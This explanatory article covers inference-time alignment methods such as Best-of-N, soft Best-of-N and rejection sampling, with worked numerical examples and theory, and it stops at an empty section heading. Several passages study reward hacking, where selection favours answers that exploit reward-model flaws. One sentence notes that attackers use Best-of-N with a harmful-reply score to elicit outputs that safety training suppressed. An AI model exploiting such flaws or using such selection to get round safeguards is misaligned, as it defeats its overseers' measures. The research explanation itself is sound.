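# Search, guided decoding and rejection sampling for aligning language models, and their limits with general preferences

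## Steering a fixed language model at decoding time

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and decoding is the step that turns those probabilities into an answer. Developers usually make a model's answers more helpful or less harmful by training it further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference-time alignment (also called "decoding-time" or "test-time" alignment) keeps the weights fixed and changes only the decoding. A program can draw several answers and keep one, reject answers until it finds a good one, adjust the probability of each next word, or search a branching set of partial answers. Each method needs a way to compare answers, and most of the literature uses a single number per answer.

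### How a model assigns probability to an answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. A sampler then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a token that marks the end comes up. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is the product of the steps:

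π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18, the product of the three. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats writing an answer as a chain of decisions. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and together they fully determine the next state. One could therefore intervene on single tokens or on the finished text.

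A language model's most probable output is not necessarily its best, so steering it toward better outputs requires some measure of quality other than the model's own probabilities. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024), a survey of decoding methods, reports that exact search for a translation model's most probable output often returned the empty string. The survey borrows an analogy to explain how this can happen. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.51, the single most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, although nobody would expect to see that.

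The fixed model that supplies the answers is the reference model, written π_ref. It is usually a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on good example answers, as in the standard pipeline that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. A policy is any rule that gives a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. The reference model is a policy, and adding a selection procedure to it produces a different policy.

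### Why steer without retraining

The reason papers give most often for steering a fixed model is that training one takes a lot of computation. The established way to train a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the grades. PPO, the most common such algorithm, involves four models at once (the policy, the reference, a value model and a reward model), as *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out. Steering avoids this training but adds computation every time the model answers a prompt. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) notes that drawing and ranking N answers takes N full generations per prompt. The computational argument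 for steering is therefore strongest when the model has modest traffic, or when the preference will change before a trained model has answered enough prompts to make up for the computation used in training.

The second reason is access. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) note in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* that customers can reach many of the strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7, only through an interface that accepts and returns text. Only the provider can retrain such a model. This argument supports some steering methods much better than others. Picking among finished answers requires only the answers, while shifting the odds of each next token requires the model's next-token probabilities. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that commercial interfaces were increasingly withholding those probabilities, partly for security.

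Steering at decoding time can serve users with different preferences. Fine-tuning produces what *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) describes as a static model, with one set of preferences built in, whereas steering lets an operator change the scoring function and keep the same model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) lists several such methods, including Amulet, which adapts each token choice to a user's preferences during the conversation, and DeRa, which imitates models trained with different strengths of preference optimisation without a separate training run for each. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) continues this line of work.

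A method that only selects among the reference model's own answers cannot return an answer that the model practically never writes. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this constraint fundamental, and theorists study it under the name "coverage".

### From pairwise judgements to one score

People find it hard to grade an answer on an absolute scale but fairly easy to say which of two answers they prefer, so developers collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to each prompt in a large set, and a labeller marks the better one. The labellers' collective preferences can be written as a preference function P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers answer y to answer y' for prompt x.

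To get from there to a score per answer, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a score r(x, y) for each answer, and sets

P(y ≻ y' | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y'))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Take two answers with scores 2 and 1. The formula gives e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 judges in 100 should pick the first. With scores of 2 and 0 the figure rises to 0.88, and with equal scores it is 0.5.

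A reward model is a network that learns such scores from the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual way to build one, which is to add a layer that outputs one number on top of the fine-tuned language model and train the whole network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the other. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

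The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy under the objective of the next subsection also stays the same. A reward of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another therefore does not establish that the second answer is better. The size of the differences does matter, since doubling all scores turns a 73% preference into an 88% one.

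How literally to take these numbers is open to dispute. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, ask in what sense a true numerical reward exists when nobody observes it and labellers supply only comparisons. They assume a true reward for convenience, but their analysis relies mostly on the ordering it induces. The Bradley–Terry assumption also excludes preference cycles, where a group of judges prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

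### The objective and its solution

Suppose a reward model is at hand. Why not simply demand the highest-scoring answer there is? Because the reward model learned from ordinary answers, and its scores mean little for text far away from those. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason to penalise drift from the reference model, along with the wish to keep some variety and not collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The measure of drift is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler),

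KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

with the sum running over all answers y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The standard objective, for each prompt, is then expected reward minus β times KL divergence:

maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The number β > 0 sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Drop x from the notation and define a new distribution

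π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Put this in place of the reward in the objective; the π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_β. So π_β is the only optimal policy, and the maximum value is β log Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the argument in nearly this form.

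This π_β is the tilted distribution, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. The formula is much older than language models. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, traces it through control theory in the 2000s, and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) finds it in information theory as early as 1966.

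A large β penalizes drift heavily and keeps the tilted distribution close to the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-reward answers that the reference model can produce. Here the reward is always divided by β, but *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* and Hu and colleagues write exp(β × reward), or the same expression with an estimated value in place of the reward, so a large β in their notation means strong steering.

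### An example with three replies

Suppose the reference model can give only three replies to some prompt. It gives reply A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so the most likely reply has the lowest reward.

At β = 1 the weights are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50 for A, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 for B and 0.2 × e² = 1.48 for C. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2.79, gives tilted probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. C has gone from least likely to most likely, but A still appears almost one time in five. At β = 2 the tilt is weaker and the three replies are almost equally likely (0.33, 0.32, 0.35), while at β = 0.5 the probability of C rises to 0.80.

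Compare the tilted distribution at β = 1 with the two obvious alternatives, doing nothing and always answering C:

| Policy | A, B, C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

Always answering C earns the most reward but scores lowest on the objective, below even the unmodified reference model, because at this β the penalty for drifting from the reference outweighs the extra reward. Whether this ranking is right depends on how far one trusts C's score of 2. If the score is accurate, the penalty needlessly discourages a good reply, but if C only looks good to the reward model, the penalty limits the damage.

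With three replies, the whole calculation can be done by hand. This is impossible for real text because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ answers of a hundred tokens. RLHF trains a model towards the tilted distribution, while decoding-time methods try to sample from it, or from something near it, without changing the reference model. It helps that Z cancels in the ratio of any two answers' probabilities. After tilting, C is 0.53/0.29, or about 1.8, times as likely as B, and this ratio can be computed from the two reference probabilities and the two rewards alone.

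### Win rate

Expected reward is an awkward measure when the reward is itself a construct, so evaluators often report a win rate instead, which is the probability that a judge prefers an answer from one policy to an answer from another, with ties counting half. To interpret a win rate, readers need to know the judge, which may be a person or a strong language model, and the opponent, which may be the reference model or an outside system.

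Win rate is defined in two ways. Sriraman and Block count the reply with the higher true reward as the winner, however small the difference. Hosseini and colleagues average the preference function, P(y ≻ y'), over answers drawn from the two policies, so a slightly better reply wins only slightly more than half the time. For the three replies, the tilted distribution at β = 1 has a win rate against the reference model of 0.71 under the first definition and 0.63 under the second, using preferences from the Bradley–Terry formula.

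An advantage of the first version is that it ignores the scale of the rewards. If the score of C changes from 2 to 100, the reference model's expected reward rises from 0.7 to 20.3, although it writes the same replies as before. The win rate of any fixed policy, judged by reward order, does not change. Sriraman and Block argue for this reason that win rate suits open-ended tasks such as dialogue better than average reward does, whereas the two measures are equivalent for answers that are simply right or wrong. The drawback is that a win rate does not show how much better the winning answers are.

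### Where each method acts

The methods differ mainly in whether they act on complete or partial answers. As Li and colleagues stress, the usual reward model learns to score complete answers. A method that works on finished text can use it directly, while one that intervenes earlier needs an estimate of how a partial answer will turn out. But intervening earlier makes it possible to detect a bad answer before generating all of it.

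Papers don't always use these names consistently. For instance, *LLMdoctor* (2026) has a baseline named "naive rejection sampling" that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, which is Best-of-N. Many systems also combine methods, for example by accepting or rejecting an answer one segment at a time. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) also includes adjustments to a model's hidden states among decoding-time methods, but these require access to the model's internals and fall outside the four methods below.

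| Method | Acts on | Basic step | Needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Whole answers, chosen | Draw N answers, keep the one with the highest reward | Finished answers |
| Rejection sampling | Whole answers, accepted or rejected | Draw an answer, accept it with a probability that rises with its reward, otherwise draw again | Finished answers |
| Guided decoding | Next tokens | Raise or lower each candidate token's probability by the reward it seems to lead to | Next-token probabilities |
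| Tree search | Partial answers in a tree | Extend several unfinished answers, score them, continue from the promising ones | Continuations of a given partial answer |

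## Best-of-N: draw several answers and keep the highest-scored

Best-of-N is the simplest way to steer a fixed model. It draws N answers to a prompt from the reference model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Its only setting is N, and it can generate all the answers in parallel because each is drawn independently.

Best-of-N has uses beyond answering prompts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mention in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned their model on answers selected by Best-of-N, and that other researchers have trained models to imitate the whole Best-of-N distribution, so that they need only one draw instead of N. Attackers also use Best-of-N, with a score that rewards harmful replies, to find those that safety training has made unlikely but not impossible.

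### The distribution it produces

Best-of-N leaves the reference model alone, but the answers it returns follow a new distribution, and this distribution has an exact formula. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N draws scores no higher than y exactly when all N draws do, which has probability F(y)ᴺ. Subtract the cases where all N score strictly lower, and what remains is the probability of returning y:

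π_N(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

This assumes that no two answers have the same reward. In the previous section's example, replies A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With N = 2, the program returns A only if both draws are A, which happens with probability 0.5² = 0.25. It returns A or B if neither draw is C, which happens with probability 0.8² = 0.64. It therefore returns B with probability 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, and C with the remaining probability of 0.36.

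| N | A, B, C | Expected reward | KL divergence | log N − (N−1)/N | Win rate over reference | N/(N+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.39, 0.36 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.06, 0.35, 0.59 | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.00, 0.16, 0.83 | 1.83 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.47 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

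Which reply Best-of-N returns depends only on the order of the rewards. If C's reward were 100 instead of 2, every column except expected reward would stay the same, whereas the tilted distribution would put nearly all its probability on C. Best-of-N can still do almost as well as the tilted distribution. A tilted distribution with the same expected reward as Best-of-2, 1.11, has a KL divergence of about 0.13, against 0.14 for Best-of-2. No policy can reach that reward with a lower KL divergence than the tilted one, so Best-of-2 drifts only slightly more than necessary here. Beirami and colleagues found similarly small gaps in their own examples.

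### Why the usual KL formula is only an upper bound

Researchers long treated log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence between Best-of-N and the reference model. This formula overestimates the divergence in every row of the table after the first, and the derivation shows why.

Lay the answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of reward, each taking up a stretch as long as its probability. A covers 0 to 0.5, B covers 0.5 to 0.8 and C covers 0.8 to 1. Drawing an answer is then the same as picking a random point u on the line and reading off the stretch it falls in. Best-of-N picks N points and keeps the rightmost, whose density is N uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence of that density from the uniform one is

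∫₀¹ N uᴺ⁻¹ log(N uᴺ⁻¹) du = log N + (N−1) × E[log u] = log N − (N−1)/N

because the average of log u under this density is −1/N. But this calculation compares positions on the line, and the program returns only an answer. The points 0.1 and 0.4 both give A. Merging different outcomes into one can never increase a KL divergence and usually lowers it, so the formula is an upper bound, which becomes exact only as every stretch shrinks to nothing.

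How far the formula overshoots depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no answer has a probability above δ, the overshoot is at most 2N(N−1)δ. For a long open-ended reply, δ is tiny and the formula works well unless N is very large. It does badly when a few answers have most of the probability. In their simplest case, the model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000. In tests on Google's Gemma 9B, the formula was already loose at N ≈ 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" They propose an estimator that uses the selected answer's probability under the reference model. It followed the true divergence closely in their examples, though they conjecture rather than prove that its average never falls below the true value.

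The error has mostly made Best-of-N look worse than it is. Papers that plotted reward against the formula overstated the method's drift, so the real trade-off between reward and drift is at least as good as in the published curves.

### Why the win rate is N/(N+1)

Suppose we compare the Best-of-N answer with a single answer from the reference model. The N candidates and the single answer are N + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest. The single answer scores highest with probability 1/(N+1), so Best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1).

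Ties lower the win rate. In the example, the opponent gives reply C one time in five, and Best-of-N can then at best tie, so its win rate approaches 0.9 rather than 1 as N grows. Without ties, the win rate is 0.91 at N = 10 and 0.99 at N = 100, so the last 90 generations add only eight percentage points.

This calculation also assumes that the same reward model selects the answer and judges the contest, so it doesn't show how often a person would prefer that answer.

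### Soft Best-of-N

Best-of-N always returns its top-scoring draw, so the only way to make it gentler is to lower N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second setting, a temperature β. The program draws N answers as before but then picks among them at random, choosing answer i with probability

exp(r(yᵢ)/β) / [exp(r(y₁)/β) + … + exp(r(y_N)/β)]

As β goes to zero this turns into ordinary Best-of-N. When β is very large the program picks uniformly among the draws, which is the same as sampling from the reference model. (The literature usually writes λ for this setting, and some papers use the letter for its inverse.)

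With N fixed, Soft Best-of-N approximates the tilted distribution. The normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all possible draws from the reference model, which nobody can compute exactly for real text. The average over N draws estimates Z, and the denominator above is N times that estimate. As N grows, the estimate converges to Z and the output's distribution approaches the tilted distribution.

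In the example with N = 2 and β = 1, Soft Best-of-N returns A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30, still far from the tilted 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The distance is subject to a bound:

KL(tilted ‖ soft) ≤ log(1 + V/N)

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model divided by the square of its mean. For the three replies V is 0.75, which gives a bound of 0.32 at N = 2 (the actual divergence is 0.13) and 0.07 at N = 10. For large N the bound is close to V/N, hence the description "O(1/n) convergence".

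V can be very large when β is small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the divergence by 0.27/N at β = 1 but by about 5,500/N at β = 0.1. The bound grows because a small β concentrates the tilted distribution on the few best answers, and N draws may include none of them. The paper also claims that no rate faster than 1/N is possible in general, but this looks wrong for small cases. With two equally likely answers whose weights exp(r/β) are 1 and 3, the divergence is 0.035 at N = 2, 0.0077 at N = 4 and 0.0017 at N = 8, so each doubling of N cuts it by more than a factor of four.

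Having two settings makes tuning harder. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one. It runs ordinary Best-of-N with a random number of draws, equal to one plus a Poisson variable. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence differs by at most 0.007 from that of the tilted distribution with the same expected reward.

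### What happens when the score is wrong

The reward model's score, which we have so far treated as the quantity to maximise, is a learned approximation. A small example shows that a few mistakes in it can ruin Best-of-N.

Suppose a model's answers are ranked by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An answer's true quality equals its rank, except that the top 1% are worthless and score well only by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. A single draw then has an average quality of 0.49, compared with 0.50 without the flaw. The average quality of Best-of-N is N/(N+1) × 0.99ᴺ⁺¹, which rises to 0.81 at N = 9 or 10, then falls to 0.36 at N = 100 and below 0.01 at N = 512. Meanwhile, the average rank of the chosen answer, N/(N+1), keeps rising. With 100 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one comes from the worthless 1%, in which case Best-of-N selects a worthless answer because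 it outscores all the others.

Most later work on this problem starts from an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023, first released in 2022). Measuring true quality at every step would have required huge numbers of human judgements, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained "proxy" reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised answers against a proxy using either Best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell.

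For Best-of-N, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fits the gain in gold score with the formula d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score at first rises in proportion to d, peaks at d = a/(2b), then declines. The coefficients a and b change smoothly with the size of the proxy model, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, so one can predict the peak for an untested proxy. When a larger language model wrote the answers, the gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar.

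Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than Best-of-N did for the same amount of optimisation. One therefore cannot use KL divergence to compare how much two methods have optimised against a reward model. At least in their setting, penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence.

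The gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment measured how one network's scores diverge from another's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy but did not identify a law for how that number affects the results. The rise and fall has held up well, and other researchers have since seen it in models trained directly on preferences, without a reward model.

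RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* gives two examples of bad answers that score highly: long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repetitions of rare tokens that happen to trigger a quirk in the reward model. On tasks with a checkable answer, no gold model is needed. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran Best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and an openly available reward model. The share of correct answers peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by N = 512.

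### Is there always one best N?

Khalaf and colleagues compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the item's value. They call the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward still rises the hacking threshold. Their main theorem is that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as N increases, so it can keep improving, keep declining, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but a rise followed by a fall is only one of the four outcomes it allows.

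The theorem as stated is also too broad, since it covers every bounded true reward. Suppose the only good answers are those that score between the 50th and 70th percentiles, plus the top 0.1%. The chance of returning a good answer is 0.20 with one draw, 0.24 with two, 0.04 with ten and over 0.99 with 5,000, so the curve turns twice. The Best-of-N curve does turn at most once if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does in the example with the worthless top 1%. That is a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but it has to be checked.

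When the true reward has a single peak, finding it is a manageable search. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm estimates the peak from a calibration set of answers with both proxy and true rewards, so someone has to obtain those true rewards first. It can set N for Best-of-N or the temperature for Soft Best-of-N, but a setting that is right on average may be wrong for a particular prompt.

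### How much a scoring error has to cost

Could a cleverer selection rule avoid the problem altogether? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much true reward any selection rule can recover from an imperfect reward model. In their framework the program may draw answers from the reference model and look at each answer's score and probability, and nothing else. They measure the quality of the reward model by its average squared error on ordinary answers,

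ε² = E[(score(y) − true reward(y))²], with y drawn from π_ref

and they measure success by regret, which is how much less true reward the program earns on average than some good comparison policy π*.

The result depends on coverage, the extent to which the reference model already writes the answers that π* favours. Huang and colleagues express it as a coefficient

C = Σ π*(y)² / π_ref(y)

which is smallest, at 1, when π* is the reference model itself. A large C means poor coverage. If π* always gives reply C from the running example, the coefficient is 1/0.2 = 5, and if that reply had a probability of one in a million, the coefficient would be a million.

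Coverage matters because ε² is an average over the reference model's answers, so a large error on a rare answer barely changes it. The same error has much more weight when averaged over the answers of a policy that favours that rare answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average scoring error on answers from π* is at most √(C × ε²).

Huang and colleagues prove that a loss of this order is sometimes unavoidable. For every selection rule, and every value of C from 16 up to the largest the reference model permits, there is some combination of true reward, reward model and comparison policy for which the regret is at least

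¼ √(C × ε²)

If the reward model is typically off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that ε² = 0.01, and C is 100, the worst-case loss is at least 0.25. Drawing more answers from the reference model does not lower this bound, because they add no information about the true reward.

Best-of-N can do worse than the floor. Up to constant factors, and once N is large enough compared with C, its regret is at most

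R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. The part that shrinks with N is the risk that none of the draws is good enough. The part that grows is the damage from scoring errors, and it follows from the same inequality as before. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the reference model, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N, and the errors it meets can be as large as √(N × ε²). Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the regret really does grow at this rate.

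Choosing N to balance the two parts gives a regret that scales with ε^(2/3), whereas the floor scales with ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the regret is about 0.046 and the floor is 0.01. In the worst case, provably no choice of N closes this gap, because N controls both how thoroughly the program searches and how far it drifts from familiar answers. Searching harder therefore means drifting further.

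However, well-tuned Best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the floor if π* never raises an answer's probability above the reference model's by more than a modest factor. Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism, a form of rejection sampling with a separate setting for drift, to reach the floor without this condition.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

If reward models fail mainly on unusual answers, one can try to detect those answers and lower their scores. This is a form of what reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism, which means using a low estimate of an option's value when that value is uncertain.

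Yu and colleagues do this by training a second, small network to predict the reward model's activations at one layer. The training needs no labels, only answers that the language model wrote to GSM8K training questions. The network predicts well for ordinary answers and badly for strange ones, so they use its prediction error to measure how strange an answer is. Their method subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest result. This adds about as much computation as running the reward model once more.

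They tested it on GSM8K, the harder math problems in MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
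| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty removes most of the decline and also raises the peak. In the last column, the program ignores the reward model's score and returns the most ordinary-looking answer. On BigBench-Hard this does far better than including the score, so using the reward model's score made the results worse on those questions. The experiments cover one small language model on questions with a single right answer, where the ordinary answer is often correct. The penalty would probably help less in creative writing, where an unusual answer may be the best one.

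Theorists have found limits to pessimism as well. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that safeguards of this kind can keep a program from finding outstanding answers when the score is informative, and that the better choice between optimism and pessimism depends on how the candidates' scores are distributed and how accurate they are. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case where pessimism fails. The rule it studies gives each answer the lowest value that any reward function consistent with the data would give it. When those functions disagree completely about which answers are good, every answer can get a value of zero, and the rule has no basis for choosing.

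### The case for plain Best-of-N

Sriraman and Block think Best-of-N was judged too harshly. They observe that in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, well-tuned Best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated algorithm or matched it with fewer samples, though Huang and colleagues report several cases where their algorithm reached a higher reward. Sriraman and Block suspect that the theory used the wrong measures, and they change how both success and error are measured.

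They measure success by the win rate over the reference model, where the answer with the higher true reward wins. They measure error by the pairwise error, which is roughly how often the reward model ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. The pairwise error is about 0.02 in the example with the worthless top 1%, because the reward model is wrong almost only when exactly one of the two answers comes from that top 1%.

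Pairwise error fits Best-of-N better than squared error does. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error a great deal but doesn't change the pairwise error or which answer Best-of-N returns. Pairwise error can also be stricter when many answers are nearly equal in quality, because a little noise in the scores scrambles their order, making the pairwise error large while the squared error stays close to zero.

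They replace the coverage coefficient too. Their measure is the share of π* that remains out of reach if one may make each of the reference model's answers at most M times as likely:

E_M = Σ max(π*(y) − M × π_ref(y), 0)

When π* always gives reply C, this is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 at M = 2 and 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0 at M = 5.

Let ε now denote the pairwise error. Sriraman and Block prove that Best-of-N falls short of π* in win rate by at most about N × ε × log(1/ε), plus E_M, the share out of reach, at M = N/log(1/ε). They also prove that no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall smaller than the minimum over M of M × ε + E_M, up to a constant. The two bounds match apart from the logarithm, so Best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible guarantee.

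This is consistent with the analysis by Huang and colleagues, whose worst cases involve very rare answers with very large rewards. Missing such an answer lowers the average reward a lot but barely changes the win rate, because it can only turn a win into a loss, and such losses are rare. The choice of analysis therefore depends on whether it matters how much better one answer is than another. A win rate is a poor guide where an occasional answer could do serious harm, because a disastrous reply lowers it no more than a slightly clumsy one does.

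Too large an N still does damage under the new measure, because the term N × ε × log(1/ε) keeps growing. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers, keeping the top N/M by score, and returning one of those at random. With N = 100 and M = 10, the program picks at random from the ten highest-scoring answers. However large N becomes, no answer is much more than M times as likely as under the reference model, and the guarantee no longer worsens as N grows.

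In the example with the worthless top 1%, this rule with M = 10 settles at an average true quality of 0.85 as N increases, slightly above Best-of-N's peak of 0.81. One returned answer in ten is still worthless, and with M = 100 nearly all are. So the rule makes it safe to spend more computation, but a badly chosen M brings the original problem back. Sriraman and Block acknowledge this and expect plain Best-of-N to remain the usual choice where people don't need to scale N freely.

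The guarantees weaken when the opponent is an outside system, as on leaderboards that compare every model with one strong competitor. The error term is then multiplied by the largest ratio, over all answers, of the competitor's probability of writing an answer to the reference model's. If the competitor often writes answers that the reference model almost never writes, this ratio can be so large that the guarantee is meaningless.

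Every result in this section is also restricted to preferences that follow a single numerical reward. Sriraman and Block still decide each contest by which answer has the higher true reward, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Their proof that Best-of-N is nearly optimal therefore assumes there are no preference cycles. If the judges' preferences among three answers do form a cycle, they will prefer one of the other two to whichever answer Best-of-N returns.

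## Rejection sampling: accept answers in proportion to their reward

Best-of-N and its soft variant only approximate the tilted distribution, which gives the best trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model. Rejection sampling draws answers from it exactly, without computing the normalising constant Z. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) traces the technique to John von Neumann in 1951.

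### The exact method

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw an answer y from the reference model and compute its reward r(y).
2. Accept y with probability exp(r(y)/β)/M, where M is the largest value of exp(r/β) over all possible answers.
3. If y fails this test, throw it away and start again.

To see why this works, consider a single round. The program draws y and accepts it with probability π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/M. Adding this up over all answers gives the probability that the round ends in an acceptance, which is Z/M. Among accepted answers, y therefore has the share

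[π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/M] / [Z/M] = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

which is the tilted distribution. Z appears only in the proof, so the program doesn't need to know it.

The three replies from before, A, B and C, have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the largest weight is M = e² = 7.39. The program accepts A with probability 1/7.39 = 0.14, B with probability 2.72/7.39 = 0.37, and C always. It accepts a given draw with probability 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.38, so it needs about 2.6 draws per answer. The accepted replies are A, B and C with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which match the target distribution.

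Best-of-3 has almost the same expected reward here (1.36, against 1.35) and always takes three draws. Its KL divergence is slightly higher, at 0.36 instead of 0.32. Rejection sampling needs fewer draws on average, but the number varies and exceeds ten about one time in 115. This is awkward when a user is waiting, but it matters less when developers use rejection sampling to filter training data and fine-tune the model on the accepted answers, a use that Li and colleagues mention.

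### How the cost grows

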